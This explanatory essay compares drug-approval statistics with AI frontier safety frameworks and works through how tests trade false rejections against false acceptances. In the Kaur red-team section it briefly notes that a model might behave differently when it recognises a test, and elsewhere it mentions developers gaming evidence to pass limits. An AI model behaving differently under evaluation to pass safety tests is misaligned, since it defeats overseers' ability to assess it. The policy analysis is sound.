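# The costs of safety criteria built to favor false rejections

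## Acceptance tests and the two ways they can be wrong

An acceptance test is a rule for deciding, on stated evidence, whether people may build, release or sell a system. A drug regulator applies one when a company asks to market a new medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers apply one, mostly to their own products, before releasing their most capable models. The evidence is never complete, so every acceptance test makes mistakes, which can be of two kinds. A false acceptance lets through a system that was not safe enough. A false rejection turns away, delays or restricts a system that was safe enough.

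Many safety tests are designed to favor false rejections because their designers would rather fail several good systems than pass one bad one. That preference is easy to understand where a bad system can kill people, but false rejections also do harm. Patients wait for a drug that works, or users go without a model that would have been safe, and those affected have a reason to press for an easier test. How far a test should favor false rejections depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common bad systems are.

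Statisticians have older names for the two errors, Type I and Type II, but which error gets which name depends on what the test is looking for. A drug trial looks for a benefit, so it starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing (the null hypothesis). A result is positive if it would be so unlikely under the null hypothesis that the analysts reject that hypothesis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), defines a Type I error as concluding that a drug has an effect when it has none, and a Type II error as failing to show an effect that exists. The agency's draft used a more familiar name for the Type I error, a "false positive conclusion", according to RAPS's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a trade-press article with the same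 title.

A dangerous-capability test looks for a harm, so a positive result means that an AI model can do something worrying, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) uses "false negative" for a case where a model has a dangerous ability, but its training to refuse harmful requests keeps the ability from showing up in the test. In a drug trial, a missed danger like this would be called a false positive.

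| | Drug trial | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | The drug works | The model has a dangerous ability |
| False positive | A useless drug passes (false acceptance) | A harmless model fails (false rejection) |
| False negative | A working drug fails (false rejection) | A dangerous model passes (false acceptance) |

Someone who applies the medical advice "keep false positives rare" to AI testing will therefore build a test that does the opposite of what they intended. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" mean the same thing in both fields, except that drug law requires effectiveness as well as safety, so a medicine that does nothing counts as a false acceptance even if it is harmless.

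### How three kinds of approval work

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug does what its maker says. The company runs trials with a control group, states in advance which outcomes (endpoints) it will measure and how it will analyze them, and submits the results to the FDA. For a long time the agency expected two such trials by default. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports former officials' concerns about the change. In June the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). If the FDA rejects a drug, the company may not sell it for that use. But a failed trial does not establish that the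 drug is useless. As the FDA points out, a trial can miss a real effect because it enrolled too few people. A company with enough money and patience can run another.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, delay or a pause. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one for misuse, Google must judge before release that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and that it has protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) well enough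 against theft. Unlike a drug maker, Google decides whether its own product is safe enough to release. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A model that fails such a test is seldom banned. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards on deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), reaching a threshold usually leads to stricter protections. If those are not ready, the company may use interim measures such as blocking some responses or substituting a weaker model in one subject area. Withdrawing the model is the last resort, and Anthropic expected to need it rarely. A false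 rejection therefore mostly means that a harmless model is released late or with filters that hinder its users.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer decides whether the argument holds, which takes more judgment than comparing a score with a threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that has reached a misuse threshold goes on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on argument. Its recommendations for the whole industry call for developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, because the company did not think it could specify the right tests in advance. Anthropic conceded that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment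 may differ greatly from another's. If a reviewer rejects a safety case as inadequate, the developer can add safeguards, gather more evidence or claim safety for a narrower use, and try again.

### Four ways to tilt a test

The most familiar way to make a test reject more is to move its cut-off. In drug trials, the conventional limit on the chance of declaring a benefit where none exists is 2.5%. The FDA sets no matching limit on the chance of missing an effective drug. Its worked example uses 80% power, which means a trial has a 20% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. The tolerated rate of false rejection in that example is eight times that of false acceptance.

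In that same trial, with the number of patients fixed, tightening the cut-off from 2.5% to 0.5% raises the share of working drugs that fail from 20% to about 41%, based on a normal-distribution calculation. Loosening it to 5% lowers the share to about 12%. The June 2026 draft guidance would let the cut-off move in either direction, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA might accept a weaker result where other evidence already favors the drug, and might find 2.5% too lenient where the drug was unlikely to work in the first place.

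Some industries set the cut-off on the estimated risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the UK nuclear regulator, which considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

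A safety margin instead makes the test trigger some distance before the point where the designer has decided danger begins. Anthropic's 2023 policy is an unusually explicit example. It measures the margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model's training would have taken without improvements in method. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level it was worried about. The margin exists because training moves in large steps and testing takes time. If a model was just under the trigger at one test, its effective compute could quadruple before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger point.

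The drawback is that any model inside the gap fails even though it is not yet dangerous by the policy's own definition. If the required protections were not ready, training would pause. Anthropic did provide for tests that turned out "overly conservative". Before training resumed, it would confirm that the model posed no such risk, build new tests and amend the policy. But it defined overly conservative as a buffer wider than sixfold, so the policy accepted false rejections within that gap.

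Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in two safety margins. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that it had selected its thresholds "to be conservative", though it admitted that it was unclear how far reaching one would translate into real harm. It also placed an "alert threshold" before each threshold to flag a model that might cross the line before the next round of testing. Google did not give the width of either margin, so an outsider cannot tell how many harmless models would fall into them. The 2026 version keeps the alert thresholds and the safety buffer, but its definition of the thresholds no longer includes the sentence about conservatism.

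A designer can also leave the line where it is and change who has to prove what. Between clearly safe and clearly dangerous systems there is usually a grey zone, in which the evidence can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Somebody has to lose when a system lands there, and a burden of proof on the applicant means that the applicant does. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way. To keep a model under the ordinary protections, the company had to make a positive showing, or rule-out, that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. The showing had four parts:

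- a compelling case that the company had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not draw useful results out of it
- informal forecasts of how much the results might improve before the next round of testing

If Anthropic could not adequately show that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that, for "a substantial period", models might carry the stronger protections without being demonstrably close to a threshold, because the company could not rule the risk out.

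Drug law places the burden of proof on the same side, since a trial begins from the assumption that the drug does nothing. How many good systems the rule rejects depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. A precise test has a narrow range of inconclusive results, so few good systems fall within it. If the test is vague, nearly every system does, and a seemingly modest requirement for proof rejects almost everything.

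The remaining way to tilt a test is to assume the worst about the conditions of use. Anthropic told its testers to assume that users might break through a model's safeguards or that thieves might steal its weights, and so to test versions without the safety training that could mask a dangerous ability. The testers also had to allow for the extra training, expert prompting and software tools that a realistic attacker might add. A model can fail under these assumptions even if the version customers receive does no harm. But the assumptions are plausible, since Anthropic's 2023 policy estimated that removing such safeguards through further training would cost less than 1% as much as training the model.

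Google gives a similar reason for leaning this way. Other people may work much harder at drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do, so the tests need some "conservatism" to compensate. Google makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into that than Google itself. There it may rely partly on observing its own progress. Google therefore drops the worst-case assumption where its reason for making it doesn't apply.

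### How tilts add up

Designers often decide separately how far each test should favor false rejections, and the combined effect can surprise them. Suppose a system must pass three independent checks, each of which wrongly fails 20% of good systems. A good system passes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the process rejects about 49% of good systems. To keep the overall figure at 20%, each check could wrongly fail only about 7%.

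The total share of good systems rejected depends on how much the checks overlap. It stays at 20% if every check fails the same good systems and reaches 60% if each fails a different set. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between, since a model that looks alarming to one group of testers will often look alarming to another.

FDA works through an example with two checks. For some diseases, a drug must show an effect on two endpoints. A migraine treatment, for instance, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each endpoint, and the two are independent, a drug that works on both has a 64% chance of passing and a 36% chance of failing. A drug with no effect on either endpoint passes both at the usual cut-off in only about 1 in 1,600 trials, far below the 1 in 40 that the agency tolerates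 for a single endpoint.

The agency has considered and refused suggestions to relax each cut-off a little to compensate, as some statisticians and companies might want. A drug that relieves the pain but does nothing for the other symptom needs luck on only one test, and a looser cut-off would make that lucky pass more likely. The agency instead recommends a larger trial with about 90% power on each endpoint, which brings the chance of passing both back to roughly 80%.

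The arithmetic reverses when success on any one endpoint is enough. With three independent endpoints, each at the 2.5% limit, a useless drug has about a 7% chance of passing at least one, and with ten it has about a 22% chance. So a reader can infer little from the strictness of an individual check without knowing whether a system must pass all the checks or only one. Safety frameworks mostly require passing all of them. A model has to stay below the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and any other risks the developer tracks, or meet the safeguards for each threshold it reaches.

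### Tilted and accurate are different things

Arguments about strictness often blur the difference between a tilted test, which trades one error for the other, and a more accurate test, which makes fewer of both. In the earlier example, tightening the cut-off from 2.5% to 0.5% with the same number of patients doubled the false rejections. With about half as many patients again, the tighter cut-off would keep false rejections at 20%. With about 90% more patients, false rejections would fall to 10%, while the chance of passing a useless drug would still fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. Gathering the extra evidence takes money and time, which can itself delay a good drug, but it does not require choosing between the people each error would harm.

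Whether a step tilts a test toward rejection or makes it more accurate can depend on the question the test is meant to answer. Testing a model without its safety training shows more accurately what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it gives a worst case for what ordinary customers will do with the released product. People who disagree about whether such a test is too strict may have different questions in mind.

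A test that rejects good systems also gives people a motive to weaken it, which they can do in three ways. In erosion, they loosen the written rule. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, contained a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, and the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In reinterpretation, the wording stays the same, but the people who apply it accept less as satisfying it. In gaming, the rule and its interpretation both stay the same, but people shape the system, or the evidence about it, so that the system passes without being any safer. For example, a company that faces a numerical limit on risk has an incentive to produce an artificially low estimate, which Koessler and colleagues count among the arguments against such limits.

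## When a test should favor rejection

Anyone deciding whether to accept a system needs two costs and one probability. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the system is bad. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting goes wrong only if the system is bad, so its expected cost is p × C_FA. Rejecting goes wrong only if the system is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

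p × C_FA < (1 − p) × C_FR

Collecting the terms that contain p on the left gives p × (C_FA + C_FR) < C_FR. Dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule, which is to accept only if

p < C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA)

The limit on the right equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is the cost of one false acceptance divided by the cost of one false rejection. If the two costs are equal, the ratio is 1 and the limit is 50%, so the decision-maker should accept any system that is more likely to be good than bad. A ratio of 9 lowers the limit to 10%, and a ratio of 99 lowers it to 1%. The costs can be measured in lives, health or money, as long as both are in the same unit.

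The same reasoning applies wherever one kind of mistake is worse than another. In machine learning, Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) analyzed how a classifier should decide when its errors carry different penalties. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the rule to decide whether a donor kidney should stay in the ordinary order of offers. Its main results treat wrongly taking a kidney out of that order as half as bad as wrongly leaving it in, so a kidney stays only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

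Arithmetic cannot determine how bad each kind of error is. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that whoever picks the acceptance threshold for the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act is deciding how much harm is tolerable. The decision rule makes that judgment explicit and shows what follows from it.

### A mild test and a strict one

Suppose 80 good systems and 20 bad ones come up for approval. A mild test passes 90% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones, so it wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly accepts 2. A strict test passes 40% of the good systems and 0.5% of the bad ones, so it wrongly rejects 48 and wrongly accepts 0.1 on average, or one for every thousand systems tested. A regulator could also reject everything without testing, which would reject all 80 good systems and accept no bad ones.

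If a false rejection costs 1 unit, a false acceptance costs as many units as the cost ratio. The total costs are then:

| | False rejections | False acceptances | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 30 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild test | 8 | 2 | 28 | 68 | 208 | 1,008 |
| Strict test | 48 | 0.1 | 49 | 51 | 58 | 98 |
| Reject everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

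Moving from the mild test to the strict one prevents 1.9 false acceptances and adds 40 false rejections. The strict test is therefore better only if one false acceptance is more than 40 / 1.9, or about 21, times as bad as one false rejection. Below that ratio the mild test is better, even though it accepts 20 times as many bad systems. The strict test accepts 32 good systems for every 0.1 bad ones, so above a ratio of 320 it is worse than rejecting everything. The mild test is worse than rejecting everything above a ratio of 36.

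The designer should apply the rule to the systems on which the two tests disagree. If every system that passes the strict test also passes the mild one, they disagree on 40 good systems and 1.9 bad ones, so about 4.5% of that group is bad. At a cost ratio of 30 the rule allows up to 3.2%, so the designer should reject the group. This agrees with the table, where the strict test is better at that ratio. It is easy to misapply the rule by using the average for all 74 systems that pass the mild test. Only 2 of those are bad, or 2.7%, which makes the mild test wrongly seem good enough.

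The break-even ratio of 21 also depends on how common bad systems are. If only 5 of the 100 were bad, the strict test would be justified only at a ratio above 100, and if 50 were bad, a ratio of 5.3 would be enough. Two people can therefore agree on how bad each error is and still disagree about strictness because they expect different shares of systems to be bad. All these figures assume that nobody modifies a bad system to get it past the test.

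### When the evidence cannot meet the limit

The example assumes that a sufficiently discriminating test exists. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much testing an AI developer would need to do for a given cost ratio. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The test results must then raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 100.

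Kaur calculates how many test prompts a model would have to answer with no harmful output to produce that shift. The calculation compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that produces harmful output half as often. If the unsafe model produces harmful output on one in 100 prompts, 915 clean answers are enough. At one in 1,000 the developer needs 9,204, and at one in 10,000 it needs 92,097. At one in 100,000 the number exceeds 900,000, far more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the practical maximum. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts.

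So a high cost ratio combined with a rare harm can produce a test that no model passes, however safe it is. The regulator may believe it has set a demanding standard when it has actually imposed a ban. Adding more prompts of the same kind is an expensive way to fix this. Kaur describes, as an example, an expert attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If three independent attacks like this all failed, the odds that the model is acceptable would rise by more than a factor of 100. Those success rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability. The estimate would also be too optimistic if a model behaved differently when it recognized a test.

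### Cut-offs for deadly and milder diseases

The data on the costs of both errors are better in drug approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a cost to each error to find the design with the lowest expected cost. They modeled a trial comparing a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They assumed the drug was equally likely to have a modest benefit (an eighth of a standard deviation in the measured outcome) or to have no benefit and cause side effects.

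Approving a useless drug exposes everyone with the disease to its side effects, while rejecting a working drug leaves them all with the disease. The trial itself can also do harm, because volunteers may take a harmful drug and each additional volunteer delays a working drug for everyone else. In the analysis, the size of the trial and the cut-off for approval are chosen together.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated these harms using the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which weights health problems from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For each disease, they added the deaths to the years lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, and they used that figure as the harm from side effects for every drug. Approving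 a useless drug is therefore about 0.1 times as harmful as missing a good one for pancreatic cancer, and about 1.4 times as harmful for prostate cancer.

| Disease | Severity | Best cut-off | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
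| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this analysis, the standard cut-off of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. It is stricter than the best value for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study. The recommended trials for milder diseases are also much larger than usual. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting the same size of benefit needs 1,345 patients per group, while the recommended prostate cancer trial has 2,414. The larger trial produces fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections, so its advantage comes from greater accuracy as well as from a different balance between the two errors.

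The headline figures changed slightly between versions. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer instead of single values. The 2017 version already had those ranges. In all three versions, the pancreatic cancer figures are above 2.5% and the prostate cancer figures are below it.

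The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best cut-off in the 2015 version rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from a false rejection, though a drug with a modest benefit would remove only part of that burden. This exaggerates the harm of missing the drug and raises the cut-off. The model also uses one figure for the side effects of every drug, although cancer drugs can be far more toxic than most.

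The 2.5% benchmark only roughly describes what the FDA does. The agency's former default of two successful trials was far stricter than a single 2.5% test. But the agency also has discretion to accept a higher risk that a drug is ineffective when seriously ill patients have few other options, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Montazerhodjat and Lo, however, found no sign of different statistical cut-offs in the published descriptions of the FDA's faster approval programs.

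### Asking patients for the ratio

The calculation can also be run backward to find the cost ratio that would justify a given cut-off. For a single conventional trial with a 2.5% cut-off, an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and even odds that the drug works, that ratio is about 4.8. It is lower than the eightfold ratio between the two error rates because the best cut-off depends on how much a small change in the cut-off would raise one error rate and lower the other. If only one drug in three works, the same cut-off implies a cost ratio of 2.4.

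In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) compared the standard cut-off with what patients said they wanted. They used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. From these choices, they estimated how much patients would lose from each kind of wrong decision. Their baseline device, if it worked, would add a year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It would also raise the 30-day death rate by 0.5 percentage points and the complication rate by 10 points.

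For that device, patients on average considered a false acceptance 3.52 times as bad as a false rejection. The best cut-off was 3.2%, a little looser than the standard one, in a trial of 600 patients per group. But patients disagreed widely. For the more risk-tolerant patients, who were more likely to have had a heart device before, the best cut-off was 9.4%. For risk-averse patients, the device was not worth having even if it worked, so the best decision in the analysis was to reject it without a trial. The best cut-off also depended on how much the device increased complications. It was 7.7% for a 5-point increase and 1.3% for a 12.5-point increase.

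Device makers and the FDA funded the study, and several of its authors worked for the manufacturers. The companies would benefit from looser cut-offs, but the published range of results lets readers see how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Surveying patients is a natural way to find the ratio here because the same people would suffer from either mistake. A survey of users would be less suitable for an AI model that could help someone build a weapon, since most potential victims may never have used the model.

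The FDA has begun to allow for this kind of calculation. Its nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps 2.5% as the usual limit for conventional trials but describes other criteria for Bayesian ones. A company and the agency could agree on how probable it must be that the drug works. In the FDA's example, a 98% probability of effectiveness leaves a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, and the decision depends on whether that chance is small enough in the context. A 2% limit corresponds to a ratio of 49 under the cost-ratio rule. The draft also describes criteria that minimize the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or failing to approve an effective one. These criteria could account for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

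Some statisticians worry about who would choose the starting probability. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, supports the draft but discusses a critique by Scott Evans and three colleagues, who fear that companies will choose assumptions that favor them and that regulators won't be able to verify those assumptions. Gelman replies that companies should state their assumptions openly and that reviewers should see how much they affect the result. The dispute matters because, in the pancreatic cancer figures, a ten-point change in the starting probability nearly doubled the acceptable rate of false approvals.

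### The case for a heavy tilt

The main medical estimates of the cost ratio are all below 5. People who want much stricter tests for dangerous technologies usually argue that the harm would be irreversible and very large, and that any delay is recoverable.

A false acceptance is worse when nobody can correct it later, and how much worse depends on what the decision-maker can take back. The FDA can withdraw a harmful drug, which protects future patients but does not help those already injured. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. The same model may therefore warrant a stricter test before an open release than before a hosted one. Permanence alone does not justify a strict test, because many permanent harms are small.

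The size of the harm has a more direct effect, but it is easy to overestimate because most bad systems that get through will not cause the worst disaster imaginable. Suppose one wrongly released system in 1,000 causes a disaster 100,000 times as bad as a false rejection, and the others do no harm. The average false acceptance is then 100 times as bad as a false rejection, so the ratio of harms is 100 and the limit on p is about 1%. Using the harm from the disaster itself instead of the average would give a ratio of 100,000 and a limit of 0.001%.

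Some arguments put no upper bound on the harm. The limit on p is then zero, and the rule rejects every system, because no finite amount of testing can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero. That may be the right conclusion about a technology that could end civilization, but it is an argument for prohibition and does not help in choosing between a mild test and a strict one. Its supporters also cannot assume that little is lost by rejecting a good system, since such a system might prevent enormous harm.

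The rule is also hard to apply because nobody has a reliable probability for an unprecedented harm. Drug regulators can look at thousands of earlier drugs, but the rates of the most catastrophic AI harms are, as Kaur notes, contested and largely unmeasured. If reasonable estimates of p run from 0.01% to 5%, the rule gives a clear answer only at the extremes. A decision-maker should accept on any of those estimates if the cost ratio is below 19, and reject on any of them if it is above 9,999. Between those ratios, the answer depends on which estimate one believes. Placing the burden of proof on the developer means treating the high estimate as correct, which is defensible if the developer can cheaply produce better evidence.

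### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when the science is uncertain, and it has weak and strong versions. In 1992, a United Nations conference adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 conference of environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin issued a stronger version. It called for precautions even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it placed the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity.

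The weak version fits the cost-ratio rule well because the rule does not require certainty. At a ratio of 99, a 2% chance that a system is bad is enough to reject it. The Rio text also accounts for the cost of precaution by calling for cost-effective measures, while strong versions tend to ignore that cost. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected in 2001 that the principle does not allow people to balance costs against benefits, however great the benefits. The writer Stewart Brand added that nothing in science is fully established, so a demand for complete proof would block everything.

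Precaution can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A regulator who refuses a drug leaves patients with an untreated disease, and one who refuses a safer machine leaves workers with the old one. A regulator who had to prove that each refusal was harmless could often neither accept nor refuse. The strong precautionary principle avoids this deadlock only if harms from new activities are given more weight than harms from going without them, and that weighting needs to be justified.

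Defenders of a strong precautionary rule reply that people have lived with existing diseases and old machines long enough to know roughly how much damage they do, whereas a new technology might cause damage with no known limit. This is a good argument where catastrophe is a real possibility, but it rests on the size and permanence of the harm, which the cost-ratio rule already counts. It gives little support to a strong precautionary rule for products whose worst effects are familiar and limited.

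### Whether delay is recoverable

If a false rejection only delays a good system, the loss is limited to the effects of the delay, which may be small compared with the system's total benefit. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being bad, and another year of testing would show whether it is. If rejection were permanent, it would be justified under the rule only when the harm from a false acceptance exceeded 19 times the full benefit of a good system. If a year's delay loses a tenth of that benefit, waiting is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 1.9 times the full benefit. Much of the case for strict tests relies on this difference. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974, showing that when one choice is irreversible, keeping the other options open has extra value.

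The calculation assumes that the extra year produces an answer. If the testers know no more after the year than before it, they face the same decision again and have lost a tenth of the benefit. Repeated delays can add up to a permanent rejection. Kaur's figures suggest that this is a real danger for very rare harms, where even many clean results would barely change the odds.

Some patients will die before a delayed drug reaches them. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite an estimate that 1% of patients with stage IV pancreatic cancer survive for five years. If an effective drug arrives five years late, nearly all the patients who were initially waiting for it will have died. Their deaths are as irreversible as those a bad drug causes, so irreversibility is a reason to avoid false rejections as well as false approvals. Delay does much less harm when a company holds back a slightly better version of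 a product its customers already have.

The people who set the test may not feel these losses equally. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to harms from drugs it approves relative to those from drugs it keeps off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market advocacy group FEE, makes the same point by contrasting the victims of a bad drug, some of whom newspapers can identify, with the "invisible graveyard" of people who die for lack of a good one.

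This argument gives a reason to expect officials to use a higher cost ratio than the public would choose, but it does not show how much higher. The argument also depends on who runs the test. An AI developer that tests its own model loses revenue from every false rejection, while outsiders may bear much of the harm from a false acceptance, so the developer may use too low a ratio. Drug regulators are under pressure to be cautious, and researchers have tried to measure how many patients were worse off because they had to wait.

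## Delayed and deterred drugs: the longest record of false rejections

Most acceptance tests leave no record of their false rejections, because people seldom find out whether a rejected system was good. Drug approval comes closest to an exception. The FDA has made thousands of dated decisions, and Congress changed the rules sharply in 1962 and 1992, so researchers can compare the drugs that arrived before and after each change. Other countries judge the same drugs at different times, so researchers can also see what happened where a drug arrived sooner. Warnings and withdrawals after a drug goes on sale reveal some of the false acceptances too.

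### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

From 1938, a US company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. A drug with inconclusive evidence therefore reached patients unless an official stopped it.

A West German company launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the applicant for better safety data, and the drug never went on general sale. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments to the drug law.

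The amendments required a company to prove that its drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The effectiveness requirement did not address what had gone wrong with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had held the drug back under the old safety rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating overpriced and ineffective drugs before the disaster, and public alarm gave his bill the votes it needed.

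### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of what the amendments had cost. He used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced afterward without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the law. By his count, companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had never been on the market) per year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 per year from 1963 to 1970.

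Peltzman argued that the drugs missing after this fall of about 60% were not useless. He reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug that disappoints them, so if the law was keeping useless drugs out, new drugs should have kept their sales better after 1962 than before. He saw no such change. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, lists his main conclusions. He concluded that the amendments and the way the FDA enforced them had doubled the cost of developing a drug and, by reducing competition, added $50 million a year to consumers' bills. He put the net loss from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year, and he found that the proportion of ineffective drugs had not fallen. If he was right, the law had increased false rejections without reducing false acceptances.

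McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), among other economists, soon challenged the estimate in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment in the journal that had published Peltzman's paper. One weakness is that a before-and-after comparison in a single country cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing, and the postwar run of antibiotics and other relatively easy discoveries may have been ending. British companies faced only a voluntary safety review, which began in 1964, yet their research also became less productive in the 1960s. Their decline was smaller than the American one, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the US decline.

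Peltzman's way of judging whether drugs worked is more doubtful. Patients often recover on their own, or feel better because they expect to, so a doctor can go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Controlled trials are designed to correct for this. After 1962 the FDA, with help from expert panels of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the drugs that it had allowed since 1938 based only on their safety. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them.

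The estimate is also a poor guide to the benefit of preventing disasters. If the amendments prevented one disaster like thalidomide every 30 years, a researcher with eight years of data would probably see no benefit. So the evidence supports Peltzman's claim that the amendments reduced the flow of new drugs, at least in part, but it gives much weaker support to his claim that patients got nothing in return. The figure of $300 million to $400 million depends on both claims.

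### The drug lag, then and now

Critics called the late arrival of medicines in the United States the "drug lag". In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients generally got new medicines sooner. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, became the standard example because British doctors used them to treat high blood pressure years before the FDA approved that use.

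One beta-blocker, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Americans avoided this harm because the FDA had never approved the drug. To judge how much of a lag was a mistake, researchers therefore need to know which of the late drugs were good, as well as how long the lag was.

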